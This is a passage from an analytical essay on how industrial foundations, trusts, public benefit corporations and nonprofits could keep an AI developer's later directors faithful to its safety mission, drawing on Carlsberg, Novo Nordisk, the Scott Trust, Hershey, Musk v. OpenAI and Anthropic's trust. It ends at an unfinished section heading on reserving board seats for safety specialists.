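The brewer J. C. Jacobsen created the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 and asked the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters, a society of leading scholars, to elect five of its members to run it, rather than letting the directors choose their successors. In his letter to the academy, quoted in the Carlsberg Foundation's *The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters* (2024), he called it the only Danish institution independent of "non-scientific motives and influences".

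The rule has lasted for 150 years. Under the Carlsberg Foundation's charter:

- Only the academy's domestic members may sit on the board.
- Directors serve five-year terms, and one term ends each year. The academy can re-elect them.
- Directors must leave after the year in which they turn 70. Those elected since April 2012 must also leave after 15 years in total.
- Any change to the charter normally needs a unanimous board, the academy's consent and the approval of the state regulator.

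Three of the five directors come from the academy's natural sciences class and two from its humanities and social sciences class, according to the Carlsberg Foundation's *Board of directors* (2025). The academy has about 500 members, and only the roughly three-quarters with Danish citizenship or other ties to Denmark can vote. Anyone trying to take over the foundation would have to win over a few hundred scholars, who joined the academy for reasons unrelated to brewing, and then wait about three years for a majority of the five seats to come up. The scholars are not completely independent of the foundation, which gives the academy a yearly grant and free offices. But those benefits mostly give them a reason to want the foundation to be rich and generous to science, which is close to what Jacobsen wanted.

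The rule about who elects the directors survived partly because the rule about ownership could be loosened. In 1970 the charter required the foundation to own at least 51% of the company's shares. In 2007 the minimum fell to just over 25% of the shares, with 51% of the votes. Since 2013 the foundation has needed only 51% of the votes. Both changes let Carlsberg raise money by selling new shares. In 2008 it used the first change to help pay for the brewing group Scottish & Newcastle, which it bought with Heineken.

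From 1970, all five directors of the Carlsberg Foundation traditionally sat on Carlsberg's board. The foundation announced that from 2023 it would propose only two of them, because an international brewer also needs directors who know the industry (Carlsberg Foundation, 2021). OpenAI, by contrast, increased the overlap between its boards in 2026.

It is hard to judge how faithful Carlsberg has been to its whole purpose. Anyone can check that the foundation still pays for research and for the museum Jacobsen founded. The charter also still contains his clause that the company should develop the art of brewing as far as possible, "regardless of immediate profit", but an outsider can't easily tell whether a board has chosen a cheaper beer over a better one. An AI developer's promise to be safe is more like the brewing clause, because outsiders can't easily check whether it is being kept.

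### Novo Nordisk replaces its board

Novo Nordisk launched Wegovy in 2021 and became Europe's most valuable company. Its American rival Eli Lilly then took much of the market, and by autumn 2025 Novo Nordisk's shares had fallen by two-thirds from their 2024 peak. The company's board suggested adding a few directors with new skills while keeping some continuity. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) said it wanted a much larger change.

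The two sides could not agree. Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that Helge Lund, the chair, and six other directors had stepped down on 14 November 2025, and that shareholders had elected four people proposed by the foundation. The foundation had published its list of candidates less than four weeks earlier. Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and the company's chief executive from 2000 to 2016, also became chair of the company.

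The foundation's stated reasons were almost entirely about performance. Sørensen said the old board had been "too slow in recognizing" changes in the market for obesity drugs, BioPharma Dive reported. He said his tasks were to help management regain its competitive lead and to prepare for a successor. Neither he nor the foundation accused the directors of neglecting research or patients.

But performance is part of this foundation's mission. Its first purpose is to provide a stable basis for Novo Nordisk's commercial and research activities, and a company that keeps losing customers can't sustain those activities for long. So the foundation was probably pursuing both performance and its mission, and the dispute doesn't show which it would put first. A better test would be a year in which sales grew while the company cut the research its founders cared about.

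Some investors welcomed tighter control, while others worried about one person holding both posts. Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen note that the foundation had described its role as "arm's length", and they quote an analyst who said the foundation could now do whatever it wanted. Norway's sovereign wealth fund abstained from the vote without giving a reason. After the meeting, only two of the five directors elected by shareholders counted as independent. Sørensen said the dual role would last two or three years. In March 2026, shareholders re-elected him and elected three new directors.

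The episode shows that a foundation can replace a board quickly, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit directors could not replace the company's chief executive in 2023. The foundation's task was easier because most investors also wanted the faster growth it was asking for. It also used its power against directors it thought too slow. If Larkfield delayed a model for three months and lost its hospital customers to a competitor, a foundation chaired by Larkfield's former chief executive could remove the cautious directors in the same way.

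### The Scott Trust and The Observer

The Scott Trust, which owns The Guardian, exists to secure the newspaper's financial and editorial independence for ever, a purpose that can conflict with profit. John Scott, whose father had edited the paper for 57 years, gave up the family's shares to create the trust in 1936, partly to protect the paper from death duties. The trust's board appoints the editor and chooses its own new members. The editor and another Guardian journalist also sit on it.

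In 1966, when The Guardian was losing money, Laurence Scott, chairman of its parent company, tried to merge it with The Times. His cousin Richard Scott defended the paper's mission by opposing the plan, which failed. Richard chaired the Scott Trust and was close to the business but did not run it.

In 2008 the trustees replaced the trust with a company, Scott Trust Limited, and became its directors. English law limits how long most private trusts can last, whereas a company can continue indefinitely. The company's constitution kept the trust's purpose and barred dividends. These changes made the legal structure more durable, but the same small group still chose its successors.

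The trust's most serious recent dispute was over The Observer, a Sunday newspaper it had owned since 1993. In December 2024 it agreed to sell the paper to Tortoise Media, a much smaller company. Journalists at The Guardian and The Observer went on strike for four days, saying the sale put The Observer's future at risk and betrayed what the trust stood for. Managers replied that Tortoise would invest in The Observer and that the sale would let The Guardian concentrate on its digital readers. The trust took a 9% stake in Tortoise, and the sale went through in April 2025.

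The trust's stated purpose names The Guardian and not The Observer, so the directors could argue that selling The Observer served that purpose. The journalists could answer that the two papers had shared staff and values for thirty years. The trust had an endowment of about £1.3 billion, so financial need is not a good explanation for the sale. With that much money, the directors were free to keep the paper or sell it, but they still had to decide what they were protecting, and the staff had no vote on the sale.

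### The Hershey Trust's attempted sale

Milton Hershey gave control of his chocolate company to a trust in 1918 to support a school for orphans in Pennsylvania. For more than eighty years the trustees chose their own successors and kept the company. By 2002 more than half of the school's money was in the company's shares, and the trustees decided to look for a buyer so they could diversify.

Workers and residents of the town of Hershey protested. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court, and a judge temporarily blocked any sale. In September the trustees voted 10 to 7 to reject a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing gum maker Wrigley. Much of the board left soon afterwards.

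Outside pressure protected Hershey's company, and perhaps his wider wishes, but not necessarily the purpose of his trust. Whether it saved the mission from the trustees, as people often say, depends on what the mission was. Hershey left his fortune to the school, and a trustee who worried about keeping most of the school's money in chocolate was taking the children's interests seriously. The protesters were mainly defending jobs and a town.

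Stopping the sale may not even have hurt the school's finances. According to Hansmann and Thomsen, Hershey's shares did much better than the industry average over the surrounding four years. They criticize an American study that treats the episode as strong evidence of inefficient management, because it concentrates on a short period around the sale.

### What the four cases have in common

| | Clarity of purpose | Source of income | Who chooses the directors | Outside oversight |
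|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsberg Foundation | Clear about science, less so about beer | Dividends from the brewer | Scholars in the academy | Academy and regulator must approve charter changes |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | Broad, and includes the company's success | Dividends and investments | Sitting directors, by a two-thirds vote | Regulator checks legality |
| Scott Trust | Clear about The Guardian, silent about The Observer | Large endowment | Sitting directors | Very little |
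| Hershey Trust | Clear about the school, unclear about the company | Dividends and investments | Sitting trustees | Attorney general and courts |

The most important thing all four share is probably a reliable income, which meant none had to ask investors for money every year to keep pursuing its purpose. The Guardian lost money for long periods, but other businesses or the endowment covered the losses.

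Clear wording helped only with the questions the founder had thought about. The Scott Trust never tried to sell The Guardian, and the Hershey trustees never tried to close the school. The fights were over The Observer and the chocolate company, whose place in the mission was uncertain. At Larkfield, the uncertain word would be "safely", which is central to the mission.

Only Carlsberg gave an outside body the power to choose directors. That makes it the best evidence that an independent appointing body can last, but it is a single case from a small, stable country. Three of the four let sitting members choose their successors, and those bodies also survived, so self-selection doesn't always lead to drift. Self-selection may do less harm when members have little to gain from betraying the purpose.

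### The foundations that are missing

All four organisations still exist and are well known, which makes them a poor sample. Suppose founders created 100 industrial foundations in 1920. By now 60 have sold their companies or gone bankrupt, and 30 of the remaining 40 still serve the founder's purpose. A study of only those 40 would give a success rate of 75%, but the rate for all 100 would be 30% if the other 60 had also lost their purpose. The Danish research has a version of this problem, because it started with foundations that controlled a company in 2003 and so excluded any that had already sold theirs.

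Not all the missing cases count against foundations. A 1969 American tax law barred private foundations from holding more than 20% of a business's voting shares, which may have ended many good arrangements along with the bad ones. Hershey's arrangement survived for unusual reasons. As with charitable foundations, a fair study would have to follow all the company-owning foundations created in a given decade, recording when each lost control of its company and whether it had already abandoned its purpose by then.

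### Why an AI developer may be different

Foundation ownership works best for a company that can pay for most of its own growth. Thomsen and colleagues think it would be a problem for many other companies, because foundations dislike diluting their ownership and outside funding may be expensive. Foundation-owned companies also tend to take less risk and grow more slowly than listed companies owned by investors. Anthropic, by contrast, has made very large commitments to buy computing power.

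Suppose a foundation owns all of Larkfield, which is worth $10 billion, and its charter requires it to keep 51% of the shares. Larkfield can raise only about $9.6 billion by selling new shares. If it needs $50 billion, the foundation's stake will fall to about 17%. The foundation could still hold two-thirds of the votes if its shares carried ten times as many votes as the new ones, much as Novo Nordisk's A shares do. OpenAI and Anthropic also separate voting power from financial stakes.

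Larkfield's foundation can use its votes to choose the directors, but it can't make investors pay for the next, more expensive model. If Larkfield has to raise money again next year, investors can tell the directors what they expect before agreeing to invest. Carlsberg's directors also needed investors for large purchases, but they could turn down a deal and go on selling beer.

Delay also does more harm to a company whose competitors move fast. A brewer that takes an extra three months to perfect a beer will probably lose a few sales, but an AI developer that waits three months may release a model that is already out of date, and then have less money and fewer customers when it faces its next decision. Even in the drug industry, where developing a product often takes a decade, Novo Nordisk went from launching Wegovy to losing most of its board in about four years.

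A developer's safety mission could also require it to fall behind or even close, as Toner suggested during OpenAI's crisis in 2023. Most industrial foundations, by contrast, have a duty to keep their company going. Their long survival shows that directors can stay loyal to a company for generations, but not that they would give up its lead to protect a hospital's patients.

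## Can the law hold later directors to the original purpose?

In Denmark, a state regulator can replace an industrial foundation's directors for gross violations of its charter, but no official has that power over a Delaware company. If Larkfield's later directors neglect its purpose, somebody has to sue them and persuade a judge that they broke a legal duty. Most of the Ben & Jerry's claims failed because the people who brought them had no right to sue, and the same problem affects each of the legal forms that AI developers have used to protect a mission.

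| | Public benefit corporation | Nonprofit | Purpose trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must a later director or trustee do? | Balance profit, affected people's interests and the public benefit | Pursue the charitable mission loyally and carefully | Use the trust's powers for its stated purpose |
| Who may sue? | Stockholders with enough shares | The attorney general, current directors and occasionally a donor | Whoever the trust document names |
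| What can a court order? | Usually a halt to a decision, seldom damages from directors | A halt, the return of assets or, in serious cases, new directors | A halt, specific action or new trustees |
| How can the purpose change? | The board proposes it and stockholders vote | The board votes, though earlier gifts may stay tied to the old purpose | By the routes in the trust document |

### What a PBC's directors owe

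Suppose Larkfield is a Delaware public benefit corporation. The Delaware Code requires its directors to balance three things but does not rank or weight them. A director who cares mainly about revenue and a little about hospital patients has arguably balanced them, and so has one with the opposite priorities.

The Code also protects directors when others think they struck the wrong balance. They have met their duty if their decision was informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Few decisions that a board has properly discussed will fail that test.

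Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. OpenAI is still private, so its stockholders need the full 2%, which is worth about $15 billion given that the Foundation's 26% stake is worth nearly $200 billion. At Anthropic, 2% would cost about $28 billion at the offer price, but since its listing anyone with about 24,100 shares has had enough to sue.

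Most stockholders have little reason to demand more caution, since an early release usually makes them money. But a few people who care about safety could pool $2 million, so Anthropic's listing has made this kind of suit much more likely, though no easier to win.

Delaware amended its PBC rules in 2020, mostly in the directors' favour. Owning the company's stock no longer counts by itself as a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would at an ordinary company. A Larkfield director with $50 million in shares could therefore vote for early release and still count as disinterested. Under another amendment, a director's failure to balance is not by itself disloyal or in bad faith if the director has no conflict, unless the charter provides otherwise. Most Delaware charters excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but they can't excuse disloyalty or bad faith.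 Someone who wins a balancing suit can therefore expect a court order at best, and probably no money from the directors.

### Dropping PBC status

The 2020 amendments also made it easier to stop being a PBC. A company used to need approval from two-thirds of the voting shares. It now needs a simple majority, unless its charter sets a higher bar, and the board must propose the change first. A decent argument for this rule is that founders and investors are more willing to try a legal form that they can leave. But it also means that the board and enough shareholders can end the protection PBC status gives a mission, without approval from a judge or state official.

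Elon Musk's AI company xAI dropped its benefit corporation status about fifteen months before the public learned of it. The company started in March 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, the state's equivalent of Delaware's form, so Delaware's voting rules did not apply. It had dropped the status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding purpose, according to Nevada records that CNBC reported on in August 2025.

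xAI had no outside body that could refuse. OpenAI does, at least formally. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to amend the article of its charter that states its public benefit. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% of the votes would be enough for a simple majority, if the charter keeps Delaware's default. But the directors would have to propose the change, and the trust elects four of the seven.

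### Why the public can't sue a nonprofit

A nonprofit's directors have no stockholders to satisfy, so they have the simpler duty of pursuing the mission with loyalty and care. Finding someone to enforce that duty is difficult. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. In OpenAI's case, the Delaware Department of Justice describes those beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

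Courts leave most enforcement of a charity's purpose to the state attorney general, because charities could face too many lawsuits if every beneficiary could sue. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, so eight billion people would be able to sue it. Courts make exceptions for current directors and for a few people with a special interest, such as some donors. The neighbours and art lovers who tried to reopen the Barnes case did not qualify.

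Directors can lose their right to sue when they leave a board. Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI director until 2023, joined Musk in accusing the directors of self-dealing, or arranging a transaction in which they had a financial interest. In March 2025 the judge rejected the claim because neither was still involved in OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025). This makes turnover more dangerous for a mission. If Larkfield were a nonprofit, the directors most likely to object to a new policy could sue while they held their seats, but probably not afterward.

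That leaves the attorneys general, who can demand documents and ask a court to block a transaction, recover a charity's assets or remove its directors. California also gives its attorney general ten years to bring many charity cases, far longer than private plaintiffs usually get. But nobody can make an attorney general sue. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's case in April 2025 and negotiated with OpenAI instead. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee OpenAI's directors, are also elected, and their successors may care less about AI.

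### What the attorneys general can enforce at OpenAI

The agreements of October 2025 gave both officials something more specific to enforce than a general duty. The California memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit, so others, such as employees or customers, could not normally sue over a broken promise. The company is not named as a separate party, though the memorandum refers to the nonprofit and its subsidiaries together as "OpenAI". California would probably start with the nonprofit and ask the court to make it use its control over the company.

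Delaware's conditions are in a statement of no objection. Not For Private Gain quotes the state's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, as saying that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

The conditions differ in how long they last and how easily OpenAI could weaken them:

| Condition | How long it lasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission in safety decisions | No end date | The full definition of a safety decision is not public |
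| The safety committee can halt a release | No end date | OpenAI must give California notice of material changes, but needs no consent |
| The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors | While it holds its Class N shares | Its own board can give up the shares |
| The Foundation must approve changes to the company's mission | While it holds its Class N shares | Nearly the same people sit on both boards |
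| The company publishes the OpenAI Charter and uses its principles | No end date | The Charter is not part of the company's certificate of incorporation |

Because of the last weakness, Not For Private Gain concludes that the Charter's promise to stop competing with a careful rival and help it instead does not legally bind the company. California could presumably object if OpenAI removed the Charter from its website. It would find it much harder to prove in court that a rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI for the promise to apply.

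The Foundation must also give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a cut in its own special rights. California can hire experts to study the plan at the Foundation's expense. Three weeks is enough time to prepare a lawsuit, but the memorandum gives the attorney general no veto, so the state would have to persuade a judge that the Foundation's directors were breaking the agreement or their duty to the mission.

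The memorandum's wording on the Foundation's own mission is loose. It keeps that mission unchanged "as of the Recapitalization", which could mean from then on or only on that day. The list of changes that require 21 days' notice includes the company's mission but not the Foundation's. A later board that wanted a vaguer purpose could amend the Foundation's certificate first, then argue that the company's mission had to match it. California would have a good reply, because the company's mission can't change without notice and a charity can't freely redirect assets it already holds.

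These powers are still much better than those in OpenAI's December 2024 plan, which would have let only shareholders act if the company ignored its mission. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general can now intervene if the Foundation keeps directors who undermine the mission, or if its safety committee allows the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. No court has tested that reading. California's November 2026 lawsuit against the Foundation and the company at least shows that the state is willing to go to court over safety.

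### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's case against OpenAI is the closest any court has come to ruling on whether an AI developer abandoned its purpose. Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He sued in federal court in August 2024, and by November his complaint had 26 claims. He dropped the fraud claims just before the trial, leaving two claims, Fortune (2026) reported.

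One of Musk's two claims was breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a charitable purpose and the recipient accepts a duty to use it that way. Musk argued that OpenAI had held his gifts on those terms and had broken them by building a business with Microsoft's money. His other claim was that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had unjustly enriched themselves.

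OpenAI replied that no such trust existed. Its lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that Musk's money had come without conditions, according to Michigan Public (2026). A donor may have a clear purpose in mind, as the Fords did, but a court needs evidence that the recipient agreed to it.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers took the claim seriously before the trial. In March 2025 she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring, partly because she was unsure that a trust existed. But she wrote that if one existed and was breached, "the balance of equities would certainly tip towards plaintiffs", according to *What the headlines miss about the latest decision*, a commentary on the ruling. OpenAI (2025) then asked her to decide the claim without a trial, arguing that Musk had no right to sue and that there was no trust to enforce. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) denied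 the request in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reported that Musk kept his standing as a donor even though he had given some of his money through an intermediary.

If Musk had won, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion. Musk also wanted Altman and Brockman removed and the for-profit company dismantled. After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took about two hours on 18 May 2026 to find unanimously that he had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed both claims, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

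Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust. He filed in August 2024, so his claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, about the breach before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and that it created its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's investment in 2023, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* explains. The jurors decided only the deadline question, not whether OpenAI had held Musk's gifts in trust or broken its promises.

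Musk said publicly that the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity. The verdict supports neither that claim nor the claim that the jury cleared OpenAI of changing its mission. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that he planned to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In the latest reported ruling, in July 2026, he won an order that could lead the same judge to consider his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft (Swift and Wilts, 2026, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*). Those claims are about competition, so they are unlikely to settle the question of OpenAI's mission.

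A three-year limit works better for a single broken promise than for gradual drift. Suppose a donor gives Larkfield money when it is a nonprofit. In year two it sets up a business, in year five it takes outside investment, and in year nine it releases the model with the hospital weakness. If the donor sues in year two, they will be told that the mission is intact and the business only funds it. If they wait until year nine, they may be told that they should have objected in year two.

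### Who can sue Anthropic's trustees?

A grandchild who is a beneficiary of a family trust can sue a trustee who wastes its money. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue, so Delaware law allows the trust document to specify who may enforce it.

Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's document names who can enforce it: the company, and groups of stockholders that have held enough of its equity for long enough. Their 2023 account doesn't give the percentages or periods. The Delaware statute they cite covers noncharitable purposes, so the attorney general probably doesn't have the role here that she has at OpenAI. Employees cannot sue as employees, nor can the hospital's patients or the public.

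This gives the right to sue mostly to people with a reason to complain about too much caution. Stockholders may sue if the trustees keep appointing directors who delay profitable models, but they are less likely to sue if those directors release a model too early. The company could also sue, but its board would normally have to decide to, and the trustees elect most of the board. If the trustees and the directors they chose both lose interest in safety, the company can't be relied on to sue.

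The seven founders, who together hold about 10% of the shares, are probably the best candidates to sue trustees who abandon the mission. If their stake meets the threshold for suing, they could do so even after leaving the company. This check would gradually weaken as they gave away most of their equity, which they have pledged to do. A charitable fund with about 5% might take over the role if its managers were willing to pay for a lawsuit that could reduce the value of their own shares.

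Anyone who sued would face a broad standard. The trust's purpose mirrors the company's, so trustees must see that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Morley and colleagues describe no rule that makes the trustees ignore profit in safety decisions, as OpenAI's directors must. A trustee could therefore defend choosing a director with a record of fast growth by saying that commercial success pays for safety research.

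A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent, which Anthropic's lawyers call a failsafe against the trustees. The required majority grows over time. Abolishing the trust already requires 85%, which protects it against a hostile vote much better than the default rule protects a PBC.

### A case: the three-week review

In its ninth year, Larkfield is a private Delaware PBC. Before its directors vote on the new model, the safety staff review it for three weeks and write a 40-page report. They estimate a 1 in 50 chance that someone will use the weakness to disrupt a hospital within three months, and they ask for nine more weeks. Managers propose to release the model now, watch for attacks and patch it. The directors read the report, question both sides for three hours and hire an outside expert, who thinks the managers' plan is risky but workable.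 They vote four to one to release the model.

An early investor with 3% of the shares sues. Three of the founding directors are ready to testify that they would never have accepted a three-week review. The judge would probably work through the case like this:

1. The investor has more than 2% of the shares, so the suit can go ahead.
2. The directors were informed. They had the report, they knew what it left open, and they heard the argument for waiting.
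3. None of them had a conflict. They own Larkfield stock, but that alone doesn't count.
4. Some people of sound judgment would have released the model, including the outside expert.

The investor would probably lose, perhaps without a trial. The investor has to show that no reasonable director would have released the model, and the founders' testimony shows only that other reasonable directors would have waited. The testimony also doesn't change what the charter means by "safely", unless the founders wrote their stricter meaning into the charter. Judges have good reasons to defer to the board, since they know less about AI than it does and review its decision already knowing the outcome. But the rule protects a careful board equally well whether or not it still shares the founders' priorities.

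Different facts could produce a different result:

| Changed fact | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Managers cut the hospital finding from the report, and most of the directors knew | The board was not properly informed, and hiding the finding suggests bad faith |
| Three directors have money in a customer that needs the model by June | Most of the majority had a conflict, so the judge would examine the decision much more closely |
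| The charter requires twelve weeks of testing after any such finding | The directors had no discretion to shorten the review |
| The directors knew that a state law required a test they skipped | Directors can't knowingly break the law, even for a good profit |
| The board had no regular way to hear about safety findings | The directors may have failed in their duty to oversee the company |

The last row has a precedent in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), in which the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a stockholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, another ice cream company, after its contaminated ice cream killed three people. The stockholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety, although it was the company's most important risk. A Larkfield investor with a single share could bring such a claim, because it concerns loyalty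 and the 2% rule applies only to suits over the balance of interests. But directors can protect themselves by setting up a reporting system and monitoring it. They don't have to respond to each report as the founders would have.

If Larkfield had a parent nonprofit and OpenAI's rule for safety decisions, the minutes of the meeting would matter more. Minutes showing that a director had changed sides after seeing the sales forecast would give an attorney general strong evidence of a breach, but minutes recording only a fear of a careless rival would not. A well-advised board would know to record the fear of a rival as the reason, not the sales forecast.

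Speed would matter under any of these rules. A judge can pause a release within days if someone with the right to sue hears about it in time, but the safety report is confidential and the investor may not learn of it until a year later. After the release, the judge can still order Larkfield to switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but an order against the directors won't recover copies that customers have already downloaded.

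## Which selection rules could keep mission-aligned directors in place?

A court would probably accept either of Larkfield's votes on the hospital finding, so the outcome depends on who holds the seats. Gadinis (2026) makes this point about OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust in slides for a course on corporate law and AI. Each gives discretion to people committed to the mission, but the legal form "never guarantees the choice" they will make.

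Founders can write rules about who chooses later directors, what candidates must show, how seats turn over and what the company discloses. The table rates these rules on four qualities. Fidelity means keeping mission-aligned people in the majority, and competence means choosing directors who can do the job. Resistance to capture is how hard it is for one interested party, such as investors or the chief executive, to control appointments. Correction is how easily someone can replace a board that is wrong, including one that sincerely believes it is serving the mission. The ratings are rough judgements because nobody has tested most of these rules at an AI developer.

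| Rule | Fidelity | Competence | Resistance to capture | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting members choose | High while most are aligned, low afterwards | High | High against outsiders, low against insiders | Low |
| Founders choose | High at first | High but narrow | High against investors | High until they leave |
| Employees choose | Mixed, since many own shares | High on the technology | Low against a popular chief executive | Medium |
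| Outside institutions choose | Medium | High in their own fields | High if several share the task | Medium |
| Public officials choose | Changes with elections | Medium | Low against political pressure | High |
| Candidates need expertise | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Candidates show a costly past decision | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Candidates sign written commitments | Low | No effect | Low | Medium |
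| Candidates have no financial interest | Medium | Lower, since fewer people qualify | High against investors | Low |
| Long, staggered terms | Protects any majority, good or bad | High | High | Low |
| Term limits | Removes loyal and disloyal alike | Mixed | Medium | Medium |
| A simple majority can remove a colleague | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| Deadlines for vacancies | Medium | Lower if the deadline is short | High | Medium |
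| Disclosure of votes and reasons | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |

### Who should do the choosing?

Sitting trustees know the job and usually know the candidates, so few people can judge a candidate's competence better. But once most of them lose interest in the mission, they will probably fill the next vacancy with someone like themselves. Founders may choose better, but only while they are around.

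OpenAI's employees tried to choose directors in November 2023, when their letter asked for two new lead independent directors and suggested Bret Taylor and Will Hurd (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). Taylor joined the board that week as its chair, though the letter may not have been the reason. The letter does show that a workforce can unite behind named candidates within days. But those employees also wanted their chief executive back and were about to sell shares, so they had interests besides the mission. Giving staff one seat to fill would use their knowledge of the models without giving them control of the board.

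Public officials can act for people who own no shares, such as a hospital's patients. But *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that governments also depend on the companies they regulate, for their own operations and sometimes for investment and taxes. A minister whose department runs on Larkfield's software might dislike a three-month delay as much as Larkfield's sales staff do.

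The remaining option is to have outside institutions choose directors, as an academy does for the Carlsberg Foundation. Neutral institutions are harder to find in AI. Danish scholars have little stake in the beer business, whereas many computer scientists own shares in AI developers, receive grants from them or hope to work for them. An academy might also pick someone eminent who never reads the board papers. Sharing the appointments among several institutions helps with the lack of neutrality. If no institution or group fills more than two of a trust's five seats, anyone who wants a majority has to win over at least two of them.

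Some critics would prefer to let investors overrule the trustees. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) summarises Fried and Reiter's complaint that investors supply the capital at OpenAI and Anthropic but can't decide how managers balance profit and mission. The complaint is reasonable, since trustees can be foolish or vain. But investors profit from early releases, so they would mostly correct a board for being too cautious, while an outside institution could also correct one for being too hasty.

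### Why is alignment hard to select for?

Anyone can say they care about safety. Kahn reported that when the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined Anthropic's trust, he said that "as a grandfather" he wanted AI to benefit humanity in the long term. There is no reason to doubt him, but someone who would release Larkfield's model immediately could sincerely say the same, because people who share that goal can still disagree about whether to give up $300 million this spring.

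Credentials are weak evidence too. When Anthropic's trust chose Vas Narasimhan as a director, Anthropic praised his part in developing more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry. That career could teach a director never to skip a trial, or it could teach them how much patients lose while a drug waits for approval.

People can also be concerned about AI without having a job title that shows it. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston worried that Anthropic's trustees lacked expertise in loss of control, but noted that Ben Bernanke had endorsed a book about it, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A committee looking only for AI researchers would have missed him. An endorsement is only a statement, but this one is stronger evidence of concern than a private assurance, because a former central banker risks looking foolish by making it in public.

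The best evidence is probably a past decision that cost the candidate something, such as resigning over a principle or stopping a profitable project. Suppose Larkfield has 100 qualified candidates, of whom 30 are mission-aligned. With invented pass rates, two tests might compare like this:

| Test | Aligned candidates who pass | Others who pass | Aligned share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
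| No test | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Say in an interview that they would put safety first | 27 | 56 | 33% |
| Show a past decision that cost them something | 18 | 7 | 72% |

The interview question hardly helps, because most candidates can guess the right answer. The second test works much better, but it also rejects 12 aligned people who have never faced such a choice. If only one candidate in ten can also follow a technical safety report, Larkfield would have about eight people to choose from using the interview, and two or three using the second test.

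Those two or three may also think alike, because the people who have made sacrifices over AI safety often come from the same few organisations. If each of five trustees judges a question correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. That falls to 80% if they all reason from the same assumptions and so make the same mistakes.

A harder interview could avoid some of this. Larkfield could give candidates the hospital report with one important experiment missing and ask what they would want to know before voting. It could also ask what evidence would persuade them to release the model, since a candidate who can't name any may be as poor a judge as one who never wants to delay a release. Candidates could still prepare good answers, but that would take more work than preparing a sentence about humanity.

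Written commitments do little to sort candidates, for the same reason, but they are more useful once a director is on the board. If a director wrote on joining that no model should go on sale with an unresolved route into a hospital, colleagues can read that sentence back before the vote. A promise to always vote for delay would go too far, because directors have to judge each case on its facts.

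Barring candidates with a financial interest addresses a problem that is easier to measure. The law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that because many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Rosenbacke and colleagues go further than a ban on shares, arguing that an independent overseer should be neither paid by the organisation nor answerable to it. Most directors would fail that test, because companies pay their directors. Larkfield could help its trustees pass it by endowing the trust at the start, so that managers could not later cut their pay.

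Even aligned, independent people can oversee a company badly. Peppiatt's *Searching for Optimal Governance on the Nonprofit Board* cites four reasons why nonprofit boards fail to challenge executives: lack of time, lack of information, unfamiliarity with the work, and a wish to avoid conflict. Caring about the mission helps mainly with the last, so a selection committee should also ask how many days a month a candidate can give. Two of Anthropic's four trustees, Neil Buddy Shah and Richard Fontaine, also run other organisations, though this doesn't show that they neglect the trust.

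Peppiatt also warns that adding procedural rules doesn't produce a proportional increase in oversight. A board required to meet five times a year instead of four may just spread the same hours over more meetings. Every extra form or meeting also takes time from people who have little of it, so Larkfield should prefer a few rules that trustees will use.

### Should some seats be reserved for safety specialists?

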